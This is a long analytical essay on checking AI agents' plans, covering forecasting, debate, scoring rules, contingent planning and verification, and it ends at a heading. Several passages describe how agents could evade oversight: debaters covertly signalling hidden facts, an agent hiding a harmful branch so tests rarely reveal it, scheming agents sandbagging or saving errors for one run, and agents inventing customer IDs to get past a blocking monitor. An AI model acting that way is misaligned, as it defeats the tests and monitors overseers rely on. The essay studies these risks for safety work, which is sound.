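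Better evidence comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, where ten professionals compete against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is no evidence of a real difference (*p* = 0.935). For an event that happens, that is the difference between forecasting 50% and 50.13%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, about the difference between forecasting 50% and 41%. The professionals still take the top four places when everyone competes individually.

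It is less clear what this means for reviewing plans. To judge a leaf of a plan, a reviewer has to forecast what will happen if the hospital takes certain steps first, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists such conditional forecasts among the things researchers have yet to show AI can do well. They are also hard to score, because if the hospital rejects the plan, there is no outcome to check the forecast against. Tournament questions cover events like elections and quarterly car deliveries, which have news coverage and usually a long record, but there may be nothing to read about one hospital's network on a Saturday night. Still, a reviewer who can cheaply get a careful probability for each of fifty leaves in minutes is much better placed than one who had to guess them all in 2024.

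### People reviewing an agent's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) showed 248 people an AI agent's step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks before the agent carried it out. They had rated three of the plans as good and three as flawed. Participants said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, and some could also edit the plan or step in while it ran. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could do neither.

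| Task | Researchers' rating | Trusted the plan | Plan succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Weekday alarm | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Return flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

Trust ranged from 79% to 94%, while success ranged from 0% to 98%. Among people who saw the plans but could not edit them, trust averaged about 87% for both good and flawed plans. Treated as forecasts of success, the trust ratings had almost no resolution in Murphy's sense, meaning they barely differed between plans that succeeded and plans that failed.

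A careful reader could have caught the fault in the currency plan. It put two trades into one step, but the agent carried out only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so the other trade never happened. The Japan plan had no such fault, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, which a reader couldn't have predicted from the plan. The credit card plan was flawed but mostly worked. So a reader who agreed with the researchers' plan ratings every time would still have been badly wrong about two of the six outcomes.

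Letting people edit the plans didn't help much. He et al. found that editing raised the currency plan's success rate from 0% to 10–13%, but it also damaged plans that had been fine, and average plan quality fell slightly. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and the participants were online workers judging errands. Today's agents write better plans, but their remaining faults aren't necessarily easier to see.

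Reviewers can actively test an agent's work and still miss a defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and some misread the evidence they had. It also isn't obvious how large a step reviewers should be shown. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one action, while someone who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

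Developers have started to give this job to models. *StepGuard* (2026) describes one called Safiron, which judges an agent's whole plan before it runs. A program creates its training examples by inserting risks into harmless plans. A model trained this way should get good at spotting faults that show in the plan's text, like the doubled-up currency trade, but it has less chance to learn about faults that leave the text unchanged, like the laboratory machine. *StepGuard* itself judges one action at a time and trains on what the agent has done and observed up to that point, so it can at least use information that arrives during the run.

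*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests such judgements as forecasts. A supervising model watches an agent in a simulated office and must decide, before each action that can't be undone, whether to let it go ahead. The supervisor loses credit for letting the agent make a mistake and for interrupting an agent that would have succeeded, so approving nearly everything, as the people with the six errands did, is no longer safe.

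## Can debate settle which action to take?

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, they meant it for choosing actions as well as answering questions. One of their main examples is choosing where to go on vacation. For a system that operates a robot, they suggested one debate per action, because the system can't work out its second action until it has taken the first. They intended debate mainly for training such a system. Once it has learned to propose actions that hold up in debate, it can propose them without one, so the actions it takes in everyday use might never be debated.

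### The vacation debate, move by move

Alice opens by proposing Alaska as the destination. The judge can't tell whether a better destination exists, so Bob names one, Bali. If the judge could reliably rank any two destinations, the debate could stop there. Alice would lose whenever Bob could name somewhere better, so she would have to open with the best destination.

Bob argues for Bali and is ahead at first because it sounds warmer. Alice then brings up the passport, and Bob recovers by pointing to the expedited service. The debate ends when one side resigns because it sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is not a reason to stop, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first move and then sure of Alaska after Alice's reply.

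Alice isn't allowed to switch from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, even if Hawaii is better than both Alaska and Bali. Bali was enough to beat Alaska, so changing her mind counts as losing. In training, this rule teaches her to open with Hawaii.

Somebody could look up passport processing times that afternoon, but the traveller will take only one of the trips and will never learn how the other would have gone. Irving and colleagues assume that the judge can compare the two trips once the facts are known, which is reasonable for a vacation.

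### Tonight or next week

Suppose the hospital can move its records tonight or wait a week. Alice argues for moving them tonight and expresses her case in hours of staff time.

| Option | What may happen | Chance | Hours if it happens | Expected hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight | The transfer overruns and the wards work on paper | 20% | 300 | 60 |
| Next week | Staff repeat the preparations | 100% | 40 | 40 |
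| Next week | The old server fails before the move | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |

By this count, moving tonight loses 60 hours and waiting loses 90. Irving and colleagues suggest this kind of summary, in which the opponent can challenge any line, for questions with many considerations. They expect it to work when the considerations simply add up, but don't know whether it works in general.

Bob might say that the chance of an overrun is 30%, which would make the options equal. That is a forecast, and the hospital will find out whether the move overruns only if it moves tonight. Bob might also dispute the 5% chance that the old server fails. If the hospital moves tonight and switches that server off, nobody will know whether it would have failed.

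Or he might add a missing line: moving tonight carries an extra 1% chance of losing an allergy note. Tonight is then the better choice only if a lost note counts for less than 3,000 hours of staff time. The judge can't learn from any record or measurement how many hours a lost note should count for. The debate has helped the judge see that the choice depends on this number, but two judges could accept every fact and forecast and still choose differently.

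In the vacation debate, Alice could also argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit uncertainty when they can justify it. This works less well for the hospital, because failing to decide by midnight amounts to choosing to wait.

### One action at a time

Debating each action separately can, in principle, work as well as debating the whole plan, provided "the right next action" means the best one given everything the hospital will do afterwards. A chess player looking for the best move takes later moves into account in the same way. But the judge then has to consider the whole plan in every debate.

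If the judge considers only the action at hand, he can approve a series of actions that don't work together as a plan. At midnight, Alice argues for closing the old system because the transfer comes next. Half an hour later, she argues for putting off the transfer until morning because the network is busy. She may be right both times, but the wards work on paper all night for no benefit. Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game, so nothing holds Alice to the transfer she promised at midnight.

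Small risks also add up. If each of fifty actions has an independent 2% chance of a serious fault, the chance of at least one fault is 64%, but none of the fifty debates is about the combined risk.

The debate rules could instead require Alice to defend each action together with the plan it serves. Bob could then object to the plan's total risk, or to what happens between the steps. At midnight, while there is still time to disconnect the laboratory machine, he could point out that it will keep writing to the old system after the transfer. If each action were debated separately, this might not come up until the last debate, about erasing the disks.

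In that last debate, at six in the morning, Bob can point to 45 actual results that are missing from the new system, whereas at midnight he could only have predicted that results would go missing. It therefore makes sense to debate the plan first and debate its most dangerous steps again when they are due. The first debate also has to cover what staff should do if the night goes differently than expected.

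### Scoring advice about an action nobody takes

The judge in a debate gives a verdict before anyone acts, so the debaters are rewarded for convincing the judge, however the action turns out. One remedy is to score their forecasts against the outcome later, but this works only for forecasts about the chosen action, because no one sees what the other actions would have led to.

Suppose the hospital can use the supplier's transfer program, which has a 60% chance of finishing by morning, or its own, which has a 10% chance. The hospital doesn't know these figures, so it asks a forecaster and uses the program with the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital uses the supplier's program, and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). If the forecaster claims that the supplier's program has only a 5% chance, the hospital uses its own, and the forecaster expects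 a score of 0.09. The forecaster therefore gets a better expected score by steering the hospital to a program that has only a 10% chance of finishing by morning. Nobody tests the false 5% forecast, because the hospital never runs the supplier's program.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They proved that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single forecaster leads them to the best action.

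Paying forecasters only for improving on earlier forecasts can still reward them for lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Earlier forecasters gave solar a two-in-three chance of making a profit and wind two in five. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one in three. If she reports this, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved on the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company makes the worse investment, solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

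*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives a remedy, with a proof. The decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen and divides the forecaster's score by that chance. Suppose the hospital uses the better-looking program 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. When it uses the other program, the score is multiplied by 20. Since 5% × 20 = 1, each forecast counts on average as if the hospital were certain to use that program. An honest forecaster expects a total of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 whichever program looks better. One who claims 5% for the supplier's program expects about 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63, so lying no longer helps the forecaster.

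Chen and colleagues also proved that a scheme can make honesty about every action the uniquely best policy only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The hospital can tolerate this when the options are two transfer programs, but if one option is to erase the disks before the transfer, the hospital would occasionally have to erase them. An AI agent that faces 10,000 decisions, each with one disastrous option that it takes one time in 1,000, would cause about ten disasters.

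A one-in-a-million chance would prevent most of the disasters but multiply the score by a million whenever one happened. The possible scores grow without limit as the chance shrinks, and a system in training would need an enormous number of decisions to learn anything from the rare ones. The hospital could rule out obviously disastrous options beforehand, but it most needs advice about options whose dangers aren't obvious.

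The threat to act at random also has to be believable. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action because a lottery selected it. If the forecaster expects the hospital to draw again when that happens, it can once more disparage an option without penalty.

Other schemes avoid the lottery but have drawbacks. The hospital could ask for a recommendation and pay according to how much it values the result, but it would first have to assign a number to every possible result, including a lost allergy note. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something that can be observed whichever action is taken.

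For example, forecasters could predict how well each program will do in a test on 1,000 old records, and the hospital could then test both programs. The forecasts would be useful only to the extent that the test results indicate how the programs would do on the real night.

Hudson's own scheme looks more like debate. Two forecasters compete, and each earns the difference between their scores. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the hospital towards a predictable outcome, because that improves the rival's score just as much. For each program, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster says 5% for the supplier's program and the other says 60%, the hospital still uses that program, and the first forecaster expects to lose by about 0.30. A forecaster who oversells the hospital's own program at 90% expects to lose by 0.64 against an honest rival.

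This is encouraging for debate because it removes the need to take bad actions at random. But the basic proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments used only a toy environment. The scheme also gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be honest about actions nobody takes, and the hospital still can't score anyone until it sees an outcome.

### Statements that change things

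Ordinary scoring rules assume that a forecast doesn't affect what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Statements in a debate about a plan can easily violate this assumption, because people hear them before they act.

Suppose managers send more staff to help with a transfer when the forecast probability of finishing on time is lower. If the forecast is 0%, they send everyone, and the transfer has a 90% chance of finishing on time. If the forecast is 100%, they send nobody, and the chance is 60%. Between these extremes, the chance falls linearly as the forecast rises. A forecast of about 69% would be accurate once the managers had reacted to it. But the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by saying 66%, after which the chance is 70%,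 because the managers send more staff in response to the lower forecast, which makes the outcome slightly easier to predict.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is a general problem. For yes-or-no forecasts with limited influence on the outcome, scoring rules can bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to an accurate one. The paper proves that this is impossible with more than two possible outcomes. The hospital could ask for one forecast with extra staff and another without, but it can test only the forecast for the option it chooses, so the forecaster can again disparage the other option.

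A debate can also have effects that nobody scores. Suppose Alice has two true arguments for waiting a week, and either would win. One is that the network will be busy tonight. The other is that the night manager is about to be dismissed. The judge reaches the same correct verdict either way, but the second argument reveals a dismissal that the judge didn't need to know about.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this freedom in the debate protocol for chance events, where Alice states a probability at each step. The judge has to tolerate small errors, of about 0.17 percentage points even in the most favourable case. Alice can therefore shift her probabilities slightly up or down to signal a hidden yes-or-no fact and still win. Each shift reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

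Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist across many rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits the signalling they studied, but it doesn't make the transcript safe to read. Their result is mathematical, so it doesn't show whether trained debaters would signal this way. For a hospital deciding when to move its records, a biased forecast is probably a more pressing concern than a leak. A leak matters more if the debaters have goals of their own and the judge can act on what they reveal.

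### From honest answers to safe conduct

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. Debaters argue about whether each action was the right next step for the research question, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the verdicts.

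The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Retraining during use keeps that share small.
4. So few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an honest agent asked which action to take next picks the right one. The first three claims limit how often it picks a wrong one. Good conduct therefore follows almost directly from the definition of honesty, but only if the judge can recognise the right action, which is the difficulty in the hospital's choice. The sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgements.

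The first claim also requires evidence that the agent isn't avoiding successful strategies in training to keep the developers from reinforcing them. Nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this. The second claim requires both a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments and judges who don't make systematic errors.

Even occasional wrong verdicts may do a lot of damage in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models a system that must learn the right answers, which could be the right actions in different situations, from verdicts alone. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels add roughly *k* mistakes in the long run. In some debate problems that a system could otherwise learn with *d* mistakes, *k* wrong verdicts force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. These are worst cases,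 so practical problems may be easier.

The third claim is about retraining, which can correct a bad habit but can't undo an action the agent has already taken. Safety therefore depends on the fourth claim and on how many bad actions it takes to cause serious harm.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, so it makes one bad choice per run on average. If sabotage takes ten bad actions, a run is almost certainly safe. But if one bad action is enough, as when the hospital erases its disks too early, 63% of runs contain at least one. A scheming agent might instead save its errors for the same run, which would make sabotage more likely even when it takes ten bad actions.

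Buhl and colleagues accept that the fourth claim fails when a few errors can do great harm. They suggest debating several candidate actions before the agent carries one out, but expect this to solve only part of the problem. They also warn that debates may miss errors that are harmful only in combination. They list the step from honesty to alignment among their open problems, and say that current techniques don't support a strong argument of this kind.

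### What recent experiments have tested

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong AI model proposed a solution to a problem, and a critic running the same model agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone. It averaged how well the judge identified right solutions and how well it identified wrong ones, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

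| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two differences are too small to count as real effects, and the first shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge checked the solution in 67–82% of the reviewed consultancy cases where its verdict was right, but in only 16–31% of the corresponding debate cases. In debate, it tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

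Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference. A single independent critique may therefore be enough for problems like these, although five pairs of models are too few to show that this holds in general.

The results of Carro and colleagues also varied with the judge. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though this drop could be due to chance. The questions already had known answers.

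Elasky and colleagues name long-horizon planning as one eventual use, but a program can check the solution to each of their problems, and submitting a wrong solution doesn't change the next problem. Neither experiment tests whether debate leads to good choices between actions whose results depend on what happens later.

*No Action Without a NOD* (2026) includes a baseline called debate for a customer-service agent. The agent's model proposes three possible next actions, and a judge picks the safest and most accurate one that follows company policy. The judge chooses between actions, but the model doesn't write the proposals in response to each other, so the method is closer to a vote by one judge than to a debate.

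In *ReplayRCA*, the supervisor can replace one pending action during a run, and the agent then continues alone. The actions have consequences in the simulated office, but the supervisor has no opponent to argue with. None of these experiments had two debaters argue over an action and then measured what happened when an agent carried it out.

A simulated office would be a good place to test this kind of debate. Two debaters could argue over a pending action, and the researchers could run the simulation once with the action and once without it. Seeing both outcomes would let them catch a debater who had unfairly disparaged the option the judge rejected.

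## How can a plan be checked when it branches on what happens?

So far, the hospital's staff follow the same steps whatever happens on the night. A sensible plan also tells them what to do if something goes wrong, so the hospital adds a check after step 3. A program compares the records in the new system with those in the old one. If they match, staff switch the wards over and erase the old disks. If they don't, staff reopen the old system, keep using it and report the failure.

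This is now a contingent plan, which says in advance what to do for each thing staff may observe along the way. A policy is a more general rule that gives an action for every situation or history of observations, whether or not anyone has written out the branches.

One yes-or-no observation gives the plan two possible courses, and each further one can double the number. With two possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, courses. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need almost nine working years. With three possible observations at each step, there are about 3.5 billion courses.

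### Which courses have to succeed?

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) defines three standards for plans that branch. A weak plan has some chance of reaching its goal, and a strong plan reaches it whatever happens. A strong cyclic plan may repeat steps, but it can always still finish, and it finishes only when it has reached its goal.

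The hospital's plan is only weak for its original goal, because the patient data stays on the old disks if the comparison fails. But the hospital could accept a second outcome, in which the old system is running again with every entry still in it. The plan is then strong for the goal of reaching either outcome, provided that reopening the old system always works. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), a paper on planning for business software, discusses plans of this kind, which reach at least one of several goals on every branch. Writing down the second goal also gives the reviewer a standard for judging the failure branch.

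The hospital could make the plan strong cyclic by having staff delete a faulty copy and try again the next Saturday, as often as necessary. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) gives the example of a robot that keeps trying to pick up an object until it succeeds. Such plans rely on what *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) calls the fairness assumption, roughly that an outcome possible on each attempt will eventually happen.

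If temporary network faults cause the failures and each attempt has an independent 70% chance of working, at least one of three attempts will work 97.3% of the time. But if the new system can't store a type of note that the old one contains, every attempt to copy a note of that type will fail. The instruction to try again is the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to find out why a copy might fail.

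None of the three standards accounts for how likely each course of events is. A plan that fails once in a million attempts and a plan that succeeds once in a million both count as weak. Any plan for a real migration is also weak, unless the model leaves out fires and power cuts. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, considers certain success a useful requirement where planners can ignore unlikely failures or design them out, as in much of manufacturing.

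### Short rules for large trees

In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk use the example of building a sand castle to show what branching adds. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't.

| Plan | Chance of a castle |
|---|---|
| Dig twice, then build | 43.75% |
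| Dig up to three times, stopping once there is a moat, then build | 46.875% |
| Keep going until the castle stands | 100%, eventually |

The second plan does better than the first and takes fewer actions on average (2.75 instead of 3). The third plan takes one line to state, but nobody could finish drawing it as a tree.

A policy can be this short because it gives an instruction once for each kind of situation, while a tree repeats the instruction on every branch where that situation comes up. If the hospital moves twenty wards one at a time, its policy might be "move the next ward, and if its comparison fails, return it to the old system and go on". That sentence covers all 1,048,576 possible courses. But Littman and colleagues point out that for some problems, the only plans that work may be exponentially long.

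The reviewer can sometimes use the same repetition. Suppose every entry starts in at least one of the two systems, and neither moving a ward nor returning it can change that. Then it stays true on every course, and the reviewer has checked two actions instead of a million courses. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes a similar method for policies that AI systems learn by trial and error. A mathematical certificate defines a safe region, and a verifier tries to prove that the system never leaves it. But somebody has to find a suitable property first, and the one in this example doesn't show that any ward will ever be moved successfully.

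### Finding a plan and checking one

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists that is certain to reach its goal, using results that Rintanen collects or proves. Each problem is as hard as any in its complexity class.

| Type of planning problem | Class |
|---|---|
| Classical: known starting point, predictable actions | PSPACE |
| Uncertain effects, planner sees everything | EXP |
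| Uncertain effects, planner sees nothing | EXPSPACE |
| Uncertain effects, planner sees some things | 2-EXP |

PSPACE problems can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description. EXP problems can need time that grows exponentially with that length, and EXPSPACE problems can need memory that grows exponentially. 2-EXP problems can need time that grows as an exponential of an exponential.

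Partial observation makes planning hard because the planner has to keep track of every state the world might be in. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible states, but about 10³⁰⁸ sets of states that the planner might be unable to tell apart. If the planner can't observe anything and the plan only has to succeed with, say, 90% probability, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a plan exists.

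A reviewer has an easier job in one respect, because somebody else has already found the plan. Littman and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a plan's chance of success is above some threshold, for plans about as long as the description of the problem. If the plan has no loops, this check is complete for PP, the class of problems that involve deciding whether more than half of all possible sequences of coin tosses lead to a certain result. Finding a loop-free plan that exceeds the threshold is complete for NP^PP, which researchers believe is harder. For plans with loops, finding and checking are both PSPACE-complete.

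To check a proof, Lean only has to go through the steps on the page, even if the proof was very hard to find. But to work out a short plan's exact chance of success, a reviewer may, in the worst case, have to add up the chances of an enormous number of possible courses of events that nobody has written down. A reviewer with a good simulator can still get a rough estimate by running the plan a few thousand times.

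### Who plays the world's moves?

Debate seems to offer a way to check a large tree without examining every branch. Irving and colleagues point out that the best first move in the board game Go depends on every possible continuation, yet a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best. This works because both players choose their moves.

In the small game below, Alice picks a row, and then somebody or something picks one of the two replies, which gives her score.

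| Alice's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Right | 2 | 14 | 2 | 8 |

If Bob picks the reply and wants Alice's score to be low, Alice goes left and gets 6. A judge who sees only this game, and knows that both players are good, can infer a lot about the rest of the table. Bob's other reply on the left must give Alice at least 6, because otherwise he would have picked it. He must also have a reply on the right that holds her to 6 or less, because otherwise she would have gone right.

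If a coin flip decides the reply instead, Alice should go right, because her average score there is 8. The judge then sees a score of 2 or 14 but can't infer anything about the other reply, because the coin flip doesn't depend on the scores.

In the hospital's plan, staff choose the actions but don't control whether the copy fails. If Bob chooses what happens after each action, he can make the copy fail, then the old server, then the backup. This tests the worst case, and almost no plan passes. Keeping the old system fails too, since Bob can also break that. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) makes a similar distinction, describing strong plans as winning strategies against an adversary and strong cyclic plans as winning strategies against nature.

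If the world's moves are chosen at random according to their probabilities, as in the coin-flipping protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate usually follows a typical course. A disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance will be missing from about 999 debates in 1,000.

Christos Papadimitriou formalized this second kind of contest as "games against nature". Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, explains that one player chooses moves, the other tosses coins, and a referee examines the finished game. The first player's claim is true exactly when the best strategy wins at least half the time. Papadimitriou proved that these games can express exactly the problems in PSPACE, just like games between two skilled players. Replacing the opponent with chance therefore doesn't make the question any easier.

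It does make a single game much weaker evidence. To tell a strategy that wins 50% of its games from one that wins 49.9%, a referee would have to watch between two and three million games. In theory this can be fixed, because any problem in PSPACE also has a game that the player wins at least two-thirds of the time if the claim is true and at most one-third of the time if it is false. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems of this type fail when the computation has to consult a black box, such as a person's judgement or a sensor. The hospital's network on a Saturday night is also a black box, so the fix may not work there.

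A compromise would let Bob name any course, as long as he also says how likely it is. If he names a one-in-a-thousand failure that would take up 50,000 hours of staff time, the judge can count it as 50 hours. This would catch a single large risk but not many small ones that add up, because Alice could truthfully answer that whichever failure Bob named was very unlikely.

### How many runs reveal a rare branch?

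If a harmful branch has probability *p* on each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001, a thousand runs all miss it 37% of the time, and a reviewer needs 2,995 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Doctors use the same calculation in reverse. If a complication hasn't occurred in *n* operations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical note for doctors, warns against recommending an operation as the method of choice based on a single study without complications. After 300 runs of the hospital's plan without a disaster, the chance of one could still be as high as about 1%.

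Testers need more runs if the planner can make the harmful branch rarer. An AI system that expected 3,000 test runs could take the harmful branch once in 100,000 runs, and the tests would then have only a 3% chance of revealing it. If hospitals later used the system for 100,000 migrations, there would be a 63% chance of it taking the harmful branch at least once. The system could also take that branch only after something that never happens in a test, and then no number of ordinary test runs would reveal it.

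Reviewers can also start the simulation with a failed comparison, rather than wait for one to occur by chance, and watch what the plan does next. If a plan has 20 steps that can each fail, testing each failure on its own takes 20 runs, testing every pair takes another 190, and testing every group of three takes another 1,140. This requires far fewer runs than random sampling, but it covers only failures that somebody has thought to list.

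### What researchers have verified so far

Marzari and colleagues found that the most mature tools check one decision at a time. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the verifier tries to prove that its policy will never choose "forward", even if the sensor readings are slightly off. A policy can pass this kind of test at every step and still cause an accident, because small errors accumulate and the policy's actions lead the robot into new situations.

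Checking many steps together is much harder. One method calculates a region guaranteed to contain every state the policy could reach, which requires overestimating the region's size. If each step added a further 10% to the size, the error would compound, and after 50 steps the region would be about 117 times too large. The verifier might then report a possible collision in a place the robot would never go.

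AI agents' plans have the same problem of scale. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies used model checking, which searches all of a system's possible states, on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

Tools can check much larger plans if somebody has drawn every branch in advance. AgentProof, one of the systems in the review, checks workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Such a graph can represent far more than 5,000 courses of action, because branches that lead to the same place can be joined. AgentProof found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows, and 55% failed a rule about human approval. But most agents choose each step as they go, so there is no complete graph to check beforehand.

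Somebody also has to translate the plan or its goal into a formal language. According to Dantas and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 96.3% in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) at judging whether plans met their specifications, but nobody had verified that the formal models it generated meant the same as the original plans. On another benchmark, the much older GPT-4o wrote planning problems in a formal language, and 96.1% of them had valid syntax but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Newer models probably do better, but a verifier that starts from a wrong translation can still approve a dangerous plan.

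Monitors that check each action just before it happens don't need a complete graph. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of customer-service agents, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, for example by inventing customer identification numbers. An agent can branch on a refusal as it does on any other observation, so a reviewer also needs to know what the agent's policy does after a refusal. The study used two small models, and nobody has replicated its exact figures. Another system, Agent-C, replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one instead of only blocking it. It raised GPT-5's compliance with rules about the order of actions from 83.7% to 100%, and GPT-5 completed slightly more tasks.

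### Proof by cases

Proofs can branch too. To prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*, a mathematician can treat even and odd *n* separately. The two terms are both even when *n* is even and both odd when *n* is odd, so their sum is even either way. These cases cover every whole number, and Lean will reject the proof if one is missing.

The hospital can make its cases exhaustive too, by wording the branch as "if the comparison has succeeded by four o'clock, go on; otherwise, keep the old system". Staff will then always have an instruction, but it may not work. "Otherwise" covers a faulty copy, a comparison that is still running and an old server that has just died, and keeping the old system is no use in the last case.

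A mathematician can also split a proof into cases without knowing which one is true. One proof shows this way that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational, so that is an example. By contrast, hospital staff can't use a branch that begins "if the copy has lost an allergy note" unless they can find out whether it has.

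A plan can be worth using even if it misses a case, whereas a proof that misses one is not a proof. For example, a migration plan that doesn't cover a one-in-a-billion failure may still be the best plan available.

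## Who splits the plan into steps, and what does that decide?

A reviewer who checks a plan in parts usually receives it already divided. The hospital's reviewers got five steps because the people who wrote the plan thought of it that way. If the plan had been divided differently, the same reviewers might have reached a different verdict.

Take the plan as it stood before anyone had mentioned the laboratory machine, and divide it by department.

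| Department | What its reviewer confirms | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wards | Staff can work on paper from midnight until the new system opens | Approve |
| Laboratory | The machine can analyse samples and save the results all night | Approve |
| IT | Staff lock the accounts before they start the transfer | Approve |
| Data protection | No patient data stays on the old disks | Approve |

All four reviewers are right about their own departments. The laboratory's reviewer, for example, is right that the machine saves its results, but she has no reason to ask what will happen to the disks that store them.

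A reviewer could instead follow a single record, such as the result of a blood sample analysed at three in the morning, and ask where the machine writes it, whether anyone copies that database afterwards, and what happens to the disks at six. The machine writes the result to the old database after the transfer has finished at half past midnight, and staff erase the disks at six, so the hospital loses the result. Any of the four reviewers could have answered these three easy questions with a phone call.

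Splitting the plan this way can also miss problems. A nurse's note from ten in the evening arrives safely, so a reviewer who follows only that note will approve the plan. Following records also doesn't show whether the wards have enough staff to work on paper. Safety engineers choose between fault tree and event tree diagrams for similar reasons. A fault tree sorts possible failures into categories, which helps engineers identify and simplify them. An event tree follows a sequence of events, each with a probability that depends on the earlier ones, and is better at showing timing.

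### What a missing branch does to judgment

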